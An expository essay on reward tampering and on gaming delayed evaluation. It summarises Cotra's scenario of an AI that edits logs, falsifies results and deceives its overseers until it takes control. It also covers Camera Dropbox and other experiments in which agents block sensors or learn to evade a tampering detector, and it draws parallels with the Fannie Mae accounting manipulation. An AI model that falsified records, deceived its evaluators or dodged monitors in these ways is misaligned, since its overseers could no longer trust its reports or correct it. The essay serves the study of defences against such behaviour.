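Sun and colleagues argue that the simulator need not share human values, because it only predicts events. But it reads the whole answer, including any claims about how well the advice will work. If developers trained a system hard against these predictions, it might learn to write answers that produce overly favourable forecasts. Their method applies less pressure, since it trains the model to imitate revised answers rather than to maximise a score from the simulator. A developer could also give the simulator only the recommended action, without the arguments for it. That would remove most of the opportunity to persuade, though the simulator would still see which action the system chose and how it worded it.

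Liang and colleagues suggest that complicated decisions may need simulations that adapt to the user's interactions over time. Such simulations would be more realistic, but they could let the assistant's words influence the outcome again.

Past events are another source of independent outcomes. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on weeks of replayed real events. After each simulated day, the agent receives a note listing what it had committed to, what happened, and statistics such as its number of false alarms. Nothing the agent writes can change these past events. A replay works for testing forecasts and warnings, but it can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

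Researchers also use "hindsight" for techniques that don't address this problem. In *HINT-SD* (2026), for instance, it means reviewing a failed task to find the steps that need correcting. That can speed up learning, but it doesn't stop an agent from influencing the evidence of failure.

### Evidence that a capable system could shape

The shopping assistant could talk to the customer but had no access to the simulator. But a system that writes software or runs a warehouse acts on the same world its principal later checks for results. In *Without specific countermeasures*, a 2022 essay on how advanced AI might escape human control, Cotra argues that judging such a system by results would eventually fail.

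In Cotra's scenario, a company trains a model on human ratings and measured performance until many copies of it can do scientific research far faster than people. The staff can no longer follow individual decisions, so they reward the system for broad results, such as profits. The system can earn its reward by producing good results or by changing records so that results look good. As it grows more capable, it could take control of everything its overseers see, including logs and bug reports. Cotra adds that by then the system would have written most of the code in the company's data centre and designed most of the hardware. An auditor who arrived a year later would have to use the same equipment.

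Delay can even help the system cheat. In *Appendices*, the Cold Takes companion to her essay, Cotra describes a model that gains access to the log of its own actions. After events show which of its predictions were wrong, the model could rewrite them to match what happened before an evaluator reads the log. An evaluator who had copied the predictions on the day the model made them would catch the change.

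A principal might try to discourage deception by using better-informed judges. For example, a model could answer questions from people who believe the Earth is flat while people who know better decide its reward. Cotra replies that the company must eventually run out of better judges, and that a model that understands its training can behave as though the best available ones were always watching. It would still have reason to deceive them where they are mistaken. Waiting longer has the same problem, because there is always a last reading that can affect the reward, and a system that can make the outcome look good until then loses no reward by doing so.

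The principal can also punish deception whenever it is discovered. Cotra expects this to reduce the bad behaviour that people can detect but to favour patience in what remains. Suppose a model has 100 crude ways of falsifying results and 10 thorough ones, and later audits expose 90 of the crude ways and one of the thorough ones. If punishment eliminates everything the audits expose, only 19 ways remain, which is a large improvement. But the thorough ones now make up almost half of the total, up from 9%, so a second audit of the same kind will expose a smaller share of the remaining ways.

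Cotra's scenario depends on three strong assumptions: the company races to build the most powerful system it can, its current methods are enough to build it, and it takes only basic precautions. She doesn't claim that all three will hold, and she isn't certain that takeover would follow if they did. She also wrote that the models of the time were too limited for experiments to settle the question.

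One reply to her argument is that AI systems could help with the checking. A principal could reward one copy of a model for exposing another's deceptions, or use slightly weaker models as supervisors. Cotra takes these ideas seriously but thinks they need great care, because people must still decide which system to believe. That is easy when one system can produce a mathematical proof, but much harder in economics or policy. The only systematic study she knew of on such debates used human debaters, and it found that the dishonest side often had a way to win.

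Good security is a more direct answer, at least while the system remains under human control. Cotra considers it more speculative that a model would edit its logs during training than that it would flatter its raters. Opportunities to edit logs may be rare, and a model caught doing so would face a heavy penalty. According to Cold Takes, a model that pursues short-term reward might tamper anyway, while one with longer-term aims might hold back to avoid the later penalty. The model with longer-term aims has less reason to make a crude change that someone will discover next month, but more reason to take lasting control of the record if it gets the chance.

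## How a longer optimisation horizon makes tampering worth learning

Ordinary training can reinforce an early move that only sets up tampering, such as the email system's request for permission to edit the order book. It does so only if the optimisation horizon covers every step from that move to the undeserved reward.

Farquhar and colleagues built a small game, Camera Dropbox, in which these steps can be counted. An agent on a four-by-four grid pushes boxes towards a hole in the bottom left corner. It earns 1 point for each box that falls in and loses 0.01 for every step it takes, up to a limit of 50 steps. The designers want it to drop one box and stop, so a camera at the other end of the bottom row points at the hole and ends the game when it detects a box falling in. But the grid has two boxes, so the agent can push one in front of the camera and then get both into the hole undetected.

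### Carrying reward back to the first move

Suppose that honest play takes 6 steps from a certain starting position and earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. In the tampering plan, the agent blocks the camera on step 5, drops the first box on step 12 and drops the second on step 20, earning 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. The designers' own scoring, which plays no part in ordinary training, gives 1 point for the first box and takes 1 away for the second. Under that scoring, honest play is still worth 0.94, but tampering is worth −0.20.

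Farquhar and colleagues trained most of their Camera Dropbox agents by value iteration, which keeps a value for every position in the game. All values start at 0. Each update then replaces a position's value with the best available sum of the next reward and the value of the position that follows:

V(s) ← max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + V(s′) ]

After one update, a position from which the next push drops the second box is worth 0.99. After two updates, the position one move earlier is worth 0.98. Reward moves back one step per update, so the second box affects the value of the starting position only at the twentieth update. The number of updates is therefore the optimisation horizon, and the two plans compare as follows:

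| Optimisation horizon | Honest play | Blocking the camera first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 6 steps | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| 12 steps | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 19 steps | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 20 steps | 0.94 | 1.80 |

With a horizon of 5 steps, the agent has no reason to approach the hole, and it fails the task. From 6 to 19 steps, honest play earns more than tampering. At 20 steps, tampering earns almost twice as much as honest play. The push that blocks the camera carries a penalty of 0.01 at every horizon, and only the later reward that training adds to it changes.

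Many developers limit the horizon with a discount factor instead of a cut-off. With γ at 0.9, honest play is worth 0.54 at the start and tampering is worth 0.36. With γ at 0.95, honest play is worth 0.72 and tampering 0.82, so training favours tampering. A discount factor is also a less reliable protection against tampering than a cut-off, because a large enough distant reward can outweigh the discount. If the second box earned 3 points, tampering would be the better plan even with γ at 0.9. A cut-off at 19 steps would exclude the second box however many points it earned.

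### What the agents learned

In the real game, Farquhar and colleagues found the same three kinds of behaviour. As the horizon grew, agents first failed the task, then played as intended, and then tampered. They also gave the agents an approval reward based on the play of an agent that behaves as intended. With accurate approval, even an agent with a horizon of one step played correctly. When they added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to play well, but at some horizons they still did so without tampering.

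The range of horizons a designer can use without encouraging tampering depends on how many more steps tampering takes than honest play. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by replacing the two solid boxes with four semi-transparent ones and varying whether the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before tampering appeared. Enlarging the grid lengthened both the honest and the tampering plans, and the overall pattern stayed much the same. Outside a toy game, a designer will seldom know the length of the shortest tampering plan, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

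Value iteration needs a list of every possible position, which is practical only in small games. Farquhar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PPO, the algorithm that Liang and colleagues used on the shopping assistant, but trained directly on the game's score. PPO makes an action more likely when the rewards after it are better than expected. If an agent happens to block the camera on step 5 and then scores twice, ordinary training credits the blocking move with the total reward from step 5 to step 20, which is 1.84. For myopic training, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded game into single steps, so the blocking move is credited only with that step's reward of −0.01 plus whatever approval it earned.

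Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

| Training | Tampered | Played as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Myopic PPO with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These figures confirm the published result but don't replicate it, since Heath did not repeat the full training runs. Only the myopic agent received approval, so the two agents differed in more than their horizon. The value-iteration experiments are better evidence about the effect of the horizon, since they varied it while keeping the rewards fixed. The assumption of exact approval is also generous, since few overseers could provide it.

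Farquhar and colleagues tested whether myopic training had worked only because its agents never discovered tampering. They started myopic training from an agent that already tampered every time. The agent stopped tampering and began to play as intended, in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the game. Myopic training therefore removes the reward for tampering even when the agent already knows how to do it.

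### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

These results concern one small game. To make a more general argument, Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, a map of what affects what in a decision problem. Squares represent decisions, diamonds represent quantities the agent maximises, and circles represent everything else. An arrow from one shape to another means that the first can directly affect the second.

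An agent has a control incentive over something if influencing it is a way to earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues take their test for such incentives from *Agent Incentives* (2021). In a diagram with a single decision, a control incentive over X is possible if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to a diamond, which represents reward.

Let a(i) be the action at step i, s(i) the state it produces and r(i) the reward for that state. Ordinary training maximises all the rewards, so each of them is a diamond. Each state affects the next one, and each reward depends on its state. For any later step j there is therefore a chain

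a(i) → s(i) → s(i+1) → … → s(j) → r(j)

Every state and reward from step i to the end of the task lies on such a chain, so the agent can have a control incentive over all of them. In Camera Dropbox, one chain leads from the push on step 5, through the blocked camera on step 12, to the point for the second box on step 20.

Under myopic training, the only diamonds are the reward and the approval for step i. Blocking the camera on step 5 still makes the second point possible, but that point no longer counts towards the action on that step, and no arrow leads from it to a reward or approval that counts. The agent therefore loses its control incentive over later states and rewards, provided the approval doesn't depend on later events. It keeps an incentive over the state it produces immediately and the two rewards for that state, so it could still gain by misleading its overseer within a single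 step.

A chain of arrows makes an incentive possible but not certain, so Everitt and colleagues use diagrams only to rule incentives out. If the penalty for each step in Camera Dropbox were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the arrows would stay the same, but honest play would earn 0.40 and tampering would earn 0. Even an agent with a long horizon would then play honestly. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) proves a formal version of this point for an earlier type of incentive, showing that a chain means some choice of numbers creates the incentive, but not that every choice does.

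That earlier definition covered anything that would raise the reward if manipulated, even if the agent couldn't manipulate it. In Camera Dropbox, for example, an agent would earn more if it always started beside the hole, but it can't choose where it starts. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised the definition for this reason and proposed control incentives, which cover only what the agent's decision can affect.

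The test also depends on an accurate diagram. *Agent Incentives* compares pairs of diagrams that describe the same situation and finds that only the one with the full causal structure shows the agent's incentives correctly. A designer who forgot that boxes can block the camera would leave out an arrow and wrongly conclude that the agent had no reason to tamper.

### When looking further ahead does not lead to more tampering

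A longer horizon usually makes an agent better at collecting reward, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step problem in which the agent makes one choice, between an upper and a lower path. Optimising one step ahead earns it 91 in total, while optimising two steps ahead earns it −91. These rewards, for example, would produce that result:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
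| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. With two steps, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. With all three, it returns to the upper path. Optimising over the whole task always earns the most reward, but adding a step to a shorter horizon doesn't always increase the reward.

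Tampering can also rise and then fall as the horizon grows. Suppose a technician checks the camera's recording on step 30 of Camera Dropbox and deducts 2 points if the agent blocked the view. An agent with a horizon of 20 to 29 steps would still tamper. An agent with a horizon of 30 steps would count the deduction, which lowers the value of tampering from 1.80 to at most −0.20, so it would play honestly. A deferred bonus deters gaming in the same way when later results are accurate. But if the agent could erase the recording before step 30, the longer horizon would give it a reason to erase the recording as well as block the camera.

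If a cut-off allows more than one step, rewards beyond it can also influence an action indirectly. Suppose training credits each action with its own reward and the next nine. The action on step 1 is then credited with rewards up to step 10. The agent's choice on step 10 affects the reward on that step, and that choice depends on rewards up to step 19. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably less harmful than optimising the whole task, but they find its effects hard to predict.

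An agent with a short horizon can also accidentally get into a position to tamper. With a horizon of 15 steps, the agent in the worked example would not set out to block the camera, because the second box falls on step 20. But if it left a box in front of the camera for some other reason, the rest of the tampering plan would take only 15 steps, and training would favour carrying it out. Similarly, an email system might ask for permission to edit the order book to correct a customer's address. An overseer would rightly approve, and the system could later use the permission to relabel a cancellation.

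Because of this possibility, Farquhar and colleagues cannot prove that a short horizon rules out every long tampering plan. They think such accidents are much less dangerous than training that searches for these plans, because few strategies look good over a long period while doing harm. That seems reasonable when tampering takes several unusual moves, but less so when the agent's ordinary work regularly brings it close to the record.

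### Changing what the agent maximises

Shortening the horizon removes the incentive to prepare for tampering, but it also stops the agent from learning useful plans from their results. Everitt and colleagues look for designs that let the agent plan far ahead without gaining from tampering. They treat tampering with the rule that calculates the reward separately from tampering with the information the agent receives. Blocking the camera in Camera Dropbox is an example of the second kind.

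In their example of the first kind, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the initial rule mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent's walking past the user corrects the rule. Two squares hold the rule's settings, and stepping on one switches the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and 1. An ordinary agent does best by setting both values to 1 and collecting everything. The detour to the settings increases its reward later, when it delivers objects that the original rule would have penalised.

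One solution, current-reward-function optimisation, makes the agent judge its future by today's rule. If S(t) is the state at step t and Θ(t) the rule in force at that step, an ordinary agent at step k maximises

R(S(k+1); Θ(k+1)) + R(S(k+2); Θ(k+2)) + …

while the redesigned agent maximises

R(S(k+1); Θ(k)) + R(S(k+2); Θ(k)) + …

Suppose a salesperson could change her commission in the payroll system from 5% to 50%. On orders of $100,000, that would raise her pay from $5,000 to $50,000. An agent of the new design would value the orders at $5,000 either way, because it judges every plan by the 5% rule in force when it makes the plan.

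An agent with this design has a reason to keep today's rule, even a mistaken one, if it takes into account that it will later follow whatever rule is then in force. In the example, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by having the agent plan as though it would always follow today's rule. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

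Even this version assumes that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world rather than on the rule's own settings. The first assumption fails if people can read the rule, because the agent might change the rule to convince them that it will cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan for corrections to the rule but gain nothing by steering them. One design treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed goal, so the agent gains nothing from feedback it knows is corrupt. But the designer must specify in advance how feedback relates to the goal, and an error there could make the agent ignore a genuine correction. Another design has the agent estimate which rule the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximise that rule. This estimate leaves out the agent's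 own influence, as does a simulator that never reads the shopping assistant's conversation. Both designs may still give the agent a reason to seek more information, perhaps by pressing the user for answers.

None of these changes protects the information the rule receives. In a second version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. If it covers the whole view and goes to the goal area, the rule counts four diamonds that aren't there. Protecting the rule doesn't help, because the rule works correctly on a false image.

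One solution Everitt and colleagues consider is to base the reward on the agent's estimate of where the diamonds are. An agent that tapes pictures over its lens must still track the real diamonds to predict what it will see once the pictures come off. The method requires observations that sometimes reveal real progress and a rule that interprets the estimate correctly, which could be difficult for a large neural network. A reward based on the complete history of actions and observations could also work in principle. In the simplest case, it would be given only for one approved sequence of actions, but a designer who knew that sequence could program it directly.

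Everitt and colleagues assess these designs by argument, without experiments. They also mention isolating or encrypting the reward process, which comes closest to locking the record, but they doubt these defences would hold indefinitely as agents become more capable.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a further method that is easier to add to existing training. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks its overseer to rate the other. Training uses only the rating and is myopic, because the overseer is supposed to have considered the long-term consequences.

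Suppose the agent can either work, which the overseer rates at 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates at 0. Pressing the button also adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. The agent currently chooses each action half the time. On average, it receives these ratings:

| How the agent gets its ratings | Working | Pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the action it took | 1 | 10 |
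| Decoupled rating | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled rating, if the button raises only its own ratings | 1 | 5 |

In ordinary training, pressing the button gets a rating 9 points higher than working. With decoupled ratings, the agent presses the button half the time whichever action the overseer is rating, so both ratings rise by 5 on average and working keeps its true lead of 1 point. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice the tampering. The last row shows where the method fails. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action, and acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't work that way. They also assume that the overseer's ratings are accurate.

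Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples and the reward signal depends on the distance between two blocks. The agent can falsify the signal by moving a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the signal was ever wrong by more than 10 points.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
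| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on a signal it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy directly. The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough measure of how often an agent moves them without an incentive.

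Myopic agents tampered far less than the ordinary agent, and the way they tampered fits the argument about accidents. They collected apples as intended and did not seek out chances to tamper, but when their route brought them close to a block, they moved it to raise the signal and then went back to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining incentive to tamper, and with the policy-gradient method, tampering fell to the 6% baseline.

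The comparison with ordinary training doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the myopic agents also received a different kind of feedback. That feedback was approval from a network trained on the true rewards, and it was probably better informed than a human overseer's approval would be. Most of the results are averages of only two training runs.

Uesato and colleagues also tried to deter an ordinary, far-sighted agent with a tampering detector. They trained the detector on labelled examples, deducted reward when its output indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode when it put the probability of tampering above 50%. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46%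 of all episodes it did so undetected.

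## How managers and employees corrupt the results that deferred pay relies on

Uesato and colleagues trained agents that could falsify their reward signal because they could reach the blocks that produced it. Senior managers are often in a similar position because they supervise the people who calculate the profit that determines the managers' own pay. If a bonus depends on several years of profit, they have several sets of accounts to influence. This happened at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, although investigators disagreed about how far its executives were motivated by pay.

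### A five-year profit target at Fannie Mae

Fannie Mae buys home mortgages from banks and raises the money by selling debt and securities. In 1999 private shareholders owned it and a federal regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), supervised it. That May its new chief executive, Franklin Raines, told investors that earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) would double in five years, from $3.23 in 1998 to $6.46 in 2003.

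Three pay plans depended on this measure, according to OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006):

| Plan | Who took part | What decided the payment | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual bonus | 744 managers and executives in 2003 | Earnings per share for the year, plus personal performance for less senior staff | $65.1 million for 2003 |
| Performance shares | 40 to 50 senior executives | Half on growth in earnings per share over three years, half on strategic goals | $51.9 million for 2001–2003 |
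| Challenge options | All employees | Earnings per share of $6.46 by 2003 | Worth an estimated $103.2 million when granted |

Raines received $90 million from 1998 to 2003, and OFHEO attributes more than $52 million of it directly to earnings targets. That figure includes all of his performance shares, although half of each award depended on strategic goals such as access to affordable housing. Counting only the half tied to earnings lowers the figure to about $37 million.

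The challenge options had a long horizon but depended on profit in a single late year. A manager paid on five years' combined profit gains nothing by moving $10 million of profit from 2001 to 2003. If only 2003 profit counts, the same move could earn her the reward. The target therefore gave managers a reason to postpone profit, the opposite of what short-term pay encourages.

The annual bonus also encouraged managers to postpone profit, because it stopped rising once earnings per share reached a maximum. Suppose a manager gets 10% of any profit above $100 million, up to $1 million a year. Her business makes $120 million this year and $100 million next year. If she reports both figures honestly, she gets $1 million this year and nothing next year. If she moves $10 million of profit into next year, she gets $1 million in each year. A two-year plan with a $2 million limit would pay her $2 million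 either way.

### How the executives reached their numbers

Some of the methods exploited the measure without falsifying anything. When a company buys back its own shares, it divides its profit among fewer shares. In notes for a 1996 board meeting, the chief financial officer, Timothy Howard, forecast that profit would grow by just under 10% a year and earnings per share by almost 12%. Without the buybacks, both would have grown by about 11%. The buybacks reduced profit because the company borrowed to pay for them, but they raised earnings per share, the measure that decided bonuses.

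Fannie Mae also bought back its own high-interest debt at a loss, which lowered the current year's profit and reduced later interest payments. In September 2003, Howard wrote to colleagues that Raines wanted third-quarter earnings of $1.79 per share, a rise of just over 10%. A $400 million buyback would have left earnings at $1.78, so Howard suggested a limit of $350 million and asked the controller, Leanne Spencer, how much of a cushion she wanted.

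In 2001, a sharp fall in interest rates pushed earnings far above the level that earned the maximum bonus. That November, Spencer told Raines that she had put an amount into the 2002 forecast "just to pull the earnings down to $6.30". She had not yet identified any transactions that would do so. According to notes from a May 2002 meeting, Howard asked why one team was trying to raise that year's income when the company was trying to push income into 2003 and 2004.

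The clearest case of tampering came before Raines announced the five-year target. When Fannie Mae paid more than face value for a mortgage, it spread the extra cost over the years it expected the loan to last. If borrowers repaid faster than expected, it had to record more of that cost at once. For 1998, its own systems put the extra charge at $439 million. The board later hired the former senator Warren Rudman and his law firm to investigate, and Rudman, Oh and colleagues (2006), in *A Report to the Special Review Committee of the Board of Directors*, describe what happened next:

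- Howard and Spencer recommended recording $240 million and deferring the other $199 million. Recording the full charge would have taken earnings below the level at which the company paid any bonuses.
- They brought forward a change in the accounting for tax credits, which added $108 million after tax. The new method was correct, but the investigators concluded that its timing served to offset the charge.
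- They moved $3.9 million from a holding account into income without any support for the entry. This was worth less than half a cent per share, but it brought the total to $3.2309. The maximum bonus required $3.23.

A three-year bonus would have removed much of the gain from the first of these steps if the company had recorded the other $199 million in the next two years. But the same two executives were in charge of those later accounts.

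They also had little to fear from the people who were supposed to check them. OFHEO found that Howard proposed the earnings targets and was responsible for the final figure used to judge whether the company met them. A pay consultant told the company's staff that the three-year targets looked too low, and that management had probably known where earnings would be when it suggested them. The internal auditors reported to Howard and held challenge options themselves. Their head, Sampath Rajappa, wrote in a speech to them that "we all have a lot of money riding on it". He had been the controller, so for a year he was in effect auditing his own work. The outside auditor, KPMG, noted the missing $199 million but approved the 1998 accounts without qualification.

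The challenge options therefore weakened auditing, the defence that deferred pay needs most. They gave the auditors the same long-term target as the executives, and so a reason to overlook entries that would help to meet it.

### What the investigators disputed

OFHEO concluded that senior managers had manipulated the accounts to increase their pay for years. Part of its evidence is how closely earnings followed the level that earned the maximum annual bonus:

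| Year | Needed for the maximum bonus | Reported | Difference in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $2.480 | $2.4764 | −0.4 |
| 1997 | $2.840 | $2.8325 | −0.8 |
| 1998 | $3.230 | $3.2309 | +0.1 |
| 1999 | $3.690 | $3.7199 | +3.0 |
| 2000 | $4.274 | $4.2874 | +1.3 |
| 2001 | $4.926 | $5.1963 | +27.0 |
| 2002 | $6.288 | $6.3137 | +2.6 |
| 2003 | $7.324 | $7.2947 | −2.9 |

Such a close match is hard to explain by luck, but it isn't enough to establish the motive. Executives who wanted to impress investors with steady growth, and who set bonus targets from their own forecasts, would have produced much the same table. In three of the eight years, the actual executives also stopped slightly short of the maximum.

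Rudman and colleagues reviewed more than four million pages and conducted over 240 interviews. They agreed that the accounting broke the rules in almost every area they examined, and that managers often knew it. But they found evidence of a bonus motive only for 1998, where the $3.9 million entry had no other plausible purpose. Elsewhere they attributed the manipulation to a wish to show smooth earnings growth. They did not find that Raines knew of the significant breaches, though they held him ultimately responsible as chief executive. Howard refused to be interviewed, and Spencer stopped cooperating partway through.

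A federal court later ruled for Howard without a trial in a shareholder suit, *In re Fannie Mae Securities Litigation* (Leon, 2012), because the shareholders had no direct evidence that he intended to deceive investors and too little circumstantial evidence. The judge, who had ruled for Raines the month before, noted that internal and external accountants had assured Howard that the accounts were accurate. The suit covered investors who bought shares from April 2001 onwards, so it didn't decide why Howard and Spencer had deferred the charge in 1998. The shareholders also had to prove intent or extreme recklessness, which is harder than showing that pay gave executives a reason to manipulate the figures.

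OFHEO estimated in May 2006 that Fannie Mae had overstated income and capital by $10.6 billion, but when the company corrected its accounts that December, it reduced its accumulated profits up to mid-2004 by $6.3 billion. It had also agreed to pay a $400 million penalty.

It is unclear how much the five-year target contributed to the manipulation. Managers were already adjusting earnings in 1996, and the company easily beat the target, earning $7.29 per share in 2003. The annual bonus and the promises to investors might have led to similar conduct even without the challenge options. Still, three-year and five-year targets failed to prevent manipulation in this case, where the people who stood to gain controlled the targets, the accounts and much of the checking.

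A firm could remove part of the temptation by basing pay on total profit over the whole period and using more than one measure. It would also need auditors who report to the board and whose pay doesn't depend on profit. Outside inspectors are a good safeguard only if the people they inspect can't get them removed. Fannie Mae's regulator, OFHEO, uncovered its case after accounting problems at its sister company, Freddie Mac, led OFHEO to examine Fannie Mae's books in 2003. Fannie Mae's executives then had lobbyists press for a law that would have cut OFHEO's budget until its director was replaced.

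### Who decides whether to correct the accounts

Recovering the pay took until 2008, almost ten years after the disputed 1998 accounts. In December 2006 OFHEO asked Raines, Howard and Spencer to return money they had received under the bonus and share plans, which could have come to more than $115 million. They settled for $31.4 million, of which Raines's share was $24.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Raines pays in Fannie Mae scandal*.

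A 2002 American law requires chief executives and chief financial officers to return incentive pay if misconduct leads their company to issue a restatement, a correction of its published accounts. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, can enforce that law. The SEC's newer clawback rule, Rule 10D-1, is meant to make recovery more routine by making companies responsible for it. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026), public companies must have a policy to recover incentive pay that current or former executives received because of figures the company later restated. If an executive got $1 million based on the published profit but would have got $600,000 based on the corrected one, she owes $400,000, and the company need not show that she did anything wrong.

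Like deferred pay, the rule lets a later, more accurate profit figure reduce what the executive keeps. The prospect of repaying $400,000 makes overstating profit less attractive before the accounts appear. But the rule also shares deferred pay's weakness, because once the accounts are out, that prospect gives her a reason to oppose correcting them.

Pyzoha (2015), in *Why do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment*, tested this second effect in an experiment. He asked senior finance executives to imagine being chief financial officer of a large listed company whose auditor had proposed a restatement that would trigger a clawback. According to the magazine CFO, those whose pay depended heavily on beating analysts' forecasts were about 40% less likely to agree to the restatement than those with less incentive pay. Pyzoha also found that auditors who specialise in the client's industry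 can be an effective check. The executives were very unlikely to try to have the auditors dismissed.

The scenario was hypothetical, so no executive stood to lose real money. A chief financial officer also doesn't decide alone whether to restate. But the result complicates earlier research, which found that companies with clawbacks restated less often. Those companies may have made fewer errors, or they may have corrected fewer of the errors they made.

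Suppose 100 companies overstate their profit and 60% of them later correct it. Now suppose clawbacks deter 20 of these companies from overstating but also make the other 80 resist correction. The table assumes that the share of errors corrected falls by 40%, from 60% to 36%. This is probably too pessimistic, since auditors and boards also influence whether a company corrects its errors.

| | Without clawbacks | With clawbacks |
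|---|---|---|
| Companies that overstate profit | 100 | 80 |
| Companies that restate | 60 | 29 |
| False accounts never corrected | 40 | 51 |

A researcher who counted restatements would see them fall by more than half, although overstatement fell by only a fifth. The number of uncorrected false accounts would rise. It would fall instead only if clawbacks deterred at least 38 of the 100 companies.

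Even so, the clawback doesn't make overstating profit more attractive. An executive who successfully resists the correction keeps money she would have kept without a clawback. The rule deters her less when she can resist the correction, and it can still leave investors with less accurate accounts.

### Large and small restatements

Executives can also influence how a company classifies a correction. In a "Big R" restatement, the company declares that its earlier accounts contained a material error (one large enough to matter to investors) and reissues those accounts. In a "little r" revision, it treats the error as immaterial to the earlier accounts and corrects the old figures in its next report. If only a Big R restatement triggers a clawback, executives have a reason to argue that an error was immaterial.

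Thompson analysed revisions that American companies made between August 2004 and 2015 and found that 45% met at least one guideline for a material error. Companies whose clawbacks were triggered only by larger corrections were more than twice as likely as others to use revisions for potentially material errors. This is what one would expect if some executives were protecting their bonuses, but it doesn't prove that they were, since her data did not directly connect the choice of a revision to a fall in the measures behind their pay.

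The SEC's rule covers both kinds of restatement, so executives can no longer avoid repayment by getting an error classed as immaterial. They can still avoid it by preventing a restatement.

Recoveries remain rare. Deep Quarry counted 50 companies that disclosed in the first half of 2025 that they had analysed whether they needed to recover pay. Only six disclosed a clawback, up from two in the first half of 2024. Some of the others may have had nothing to recover, because the correction was too small to change a bonus or didn't affect the measures the bonus depended on. Still, an executive deciding whether to overstate profit will consider the odds of having to repay. *Clawback enforcement heterogeneity and the horizon of executive pay* describes enforcement as infrequent compared with restatements, and lists resistance to restating and lawsuits against recovery among the obstacles.

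A board can reduce the conflict of interest by having directors with no incentive pay decide, together with the auditor, whether to restate. It could also reduce the repayment for an executive who reports an error before anyone else finds it. That would weaken the deterrent somewhat, but executives would be better off reporting an error than concealing it. The SEC's rule leaves companies little room to forgive repayments, so a board would have to reward disclosure some other way.

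### Switching to manipulation that leaves honest accounts

A manager who worries about a restatement can raise profit without making a false entry by postponing maintenance, cutting research or offering customers discounts to buy early. The lower costs or higher sales are real, so the company will not have to restate its accounts.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions*, found that after companies voluntarily adopted clawbacks, some managed profit less by adjusting accruals and more through real transactions management, which means changing what the business does in order to hit a profit figure. These changes included cuts to research and other discretionary spending. A later paper, *Clawback provision adoption, corporate governance, and investment decisions*, summarises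 the result as no fall in total earnings management.

The switch happened mostly in companies whose managers were under more pressure to meet profit goals, such as fast-growing firms with many short-term investors. It improved their profits and share performance, but Chan and colleagues found that this trend reversed after three years.

A clawback won't recover a bonus that rose because the company cut research, since the accounts were accurate. But a bonus that stays at risk for four or five years can fall when the missing research begins to hurt results. Clawbacks discourage false entries, while deferred pay catches more of the real cuts that managers make instead. A company that adopts only a clawback may mainly change how its managers game the measure.

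Other researchers doubt that all of these cuts were gaming. Some link lower research spending under clawbacks to better governance or to less wasteful investment, since a company that stops funding poor projects would also spend less. But for the companies that Chan and colleagues studied, the reversal after three years fits gaming better, because ending bad projects should not make later results worse.

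### Handing the record to someone else

A principal can lengthen the wait for pay while shortening the time that the agent controls the record. Suppose a bank defers a loan officer's bonus for six years, and one of her loans begins to fail in the third year. She can report the problem and lose $10,000 of her bonus, or refinance the loan so that it looks healthy. If she refinances, she loses $30,000 if someone finds out before payday and nothing otherwise. On average, she does better by hiding the problem unless the chance of discovery is more than one in three.

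| Who controls the loan file | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of hiding | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same officer for all six years | 20% | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| A colleague from the end of year three | 80% | $24,000 | $10,000 |

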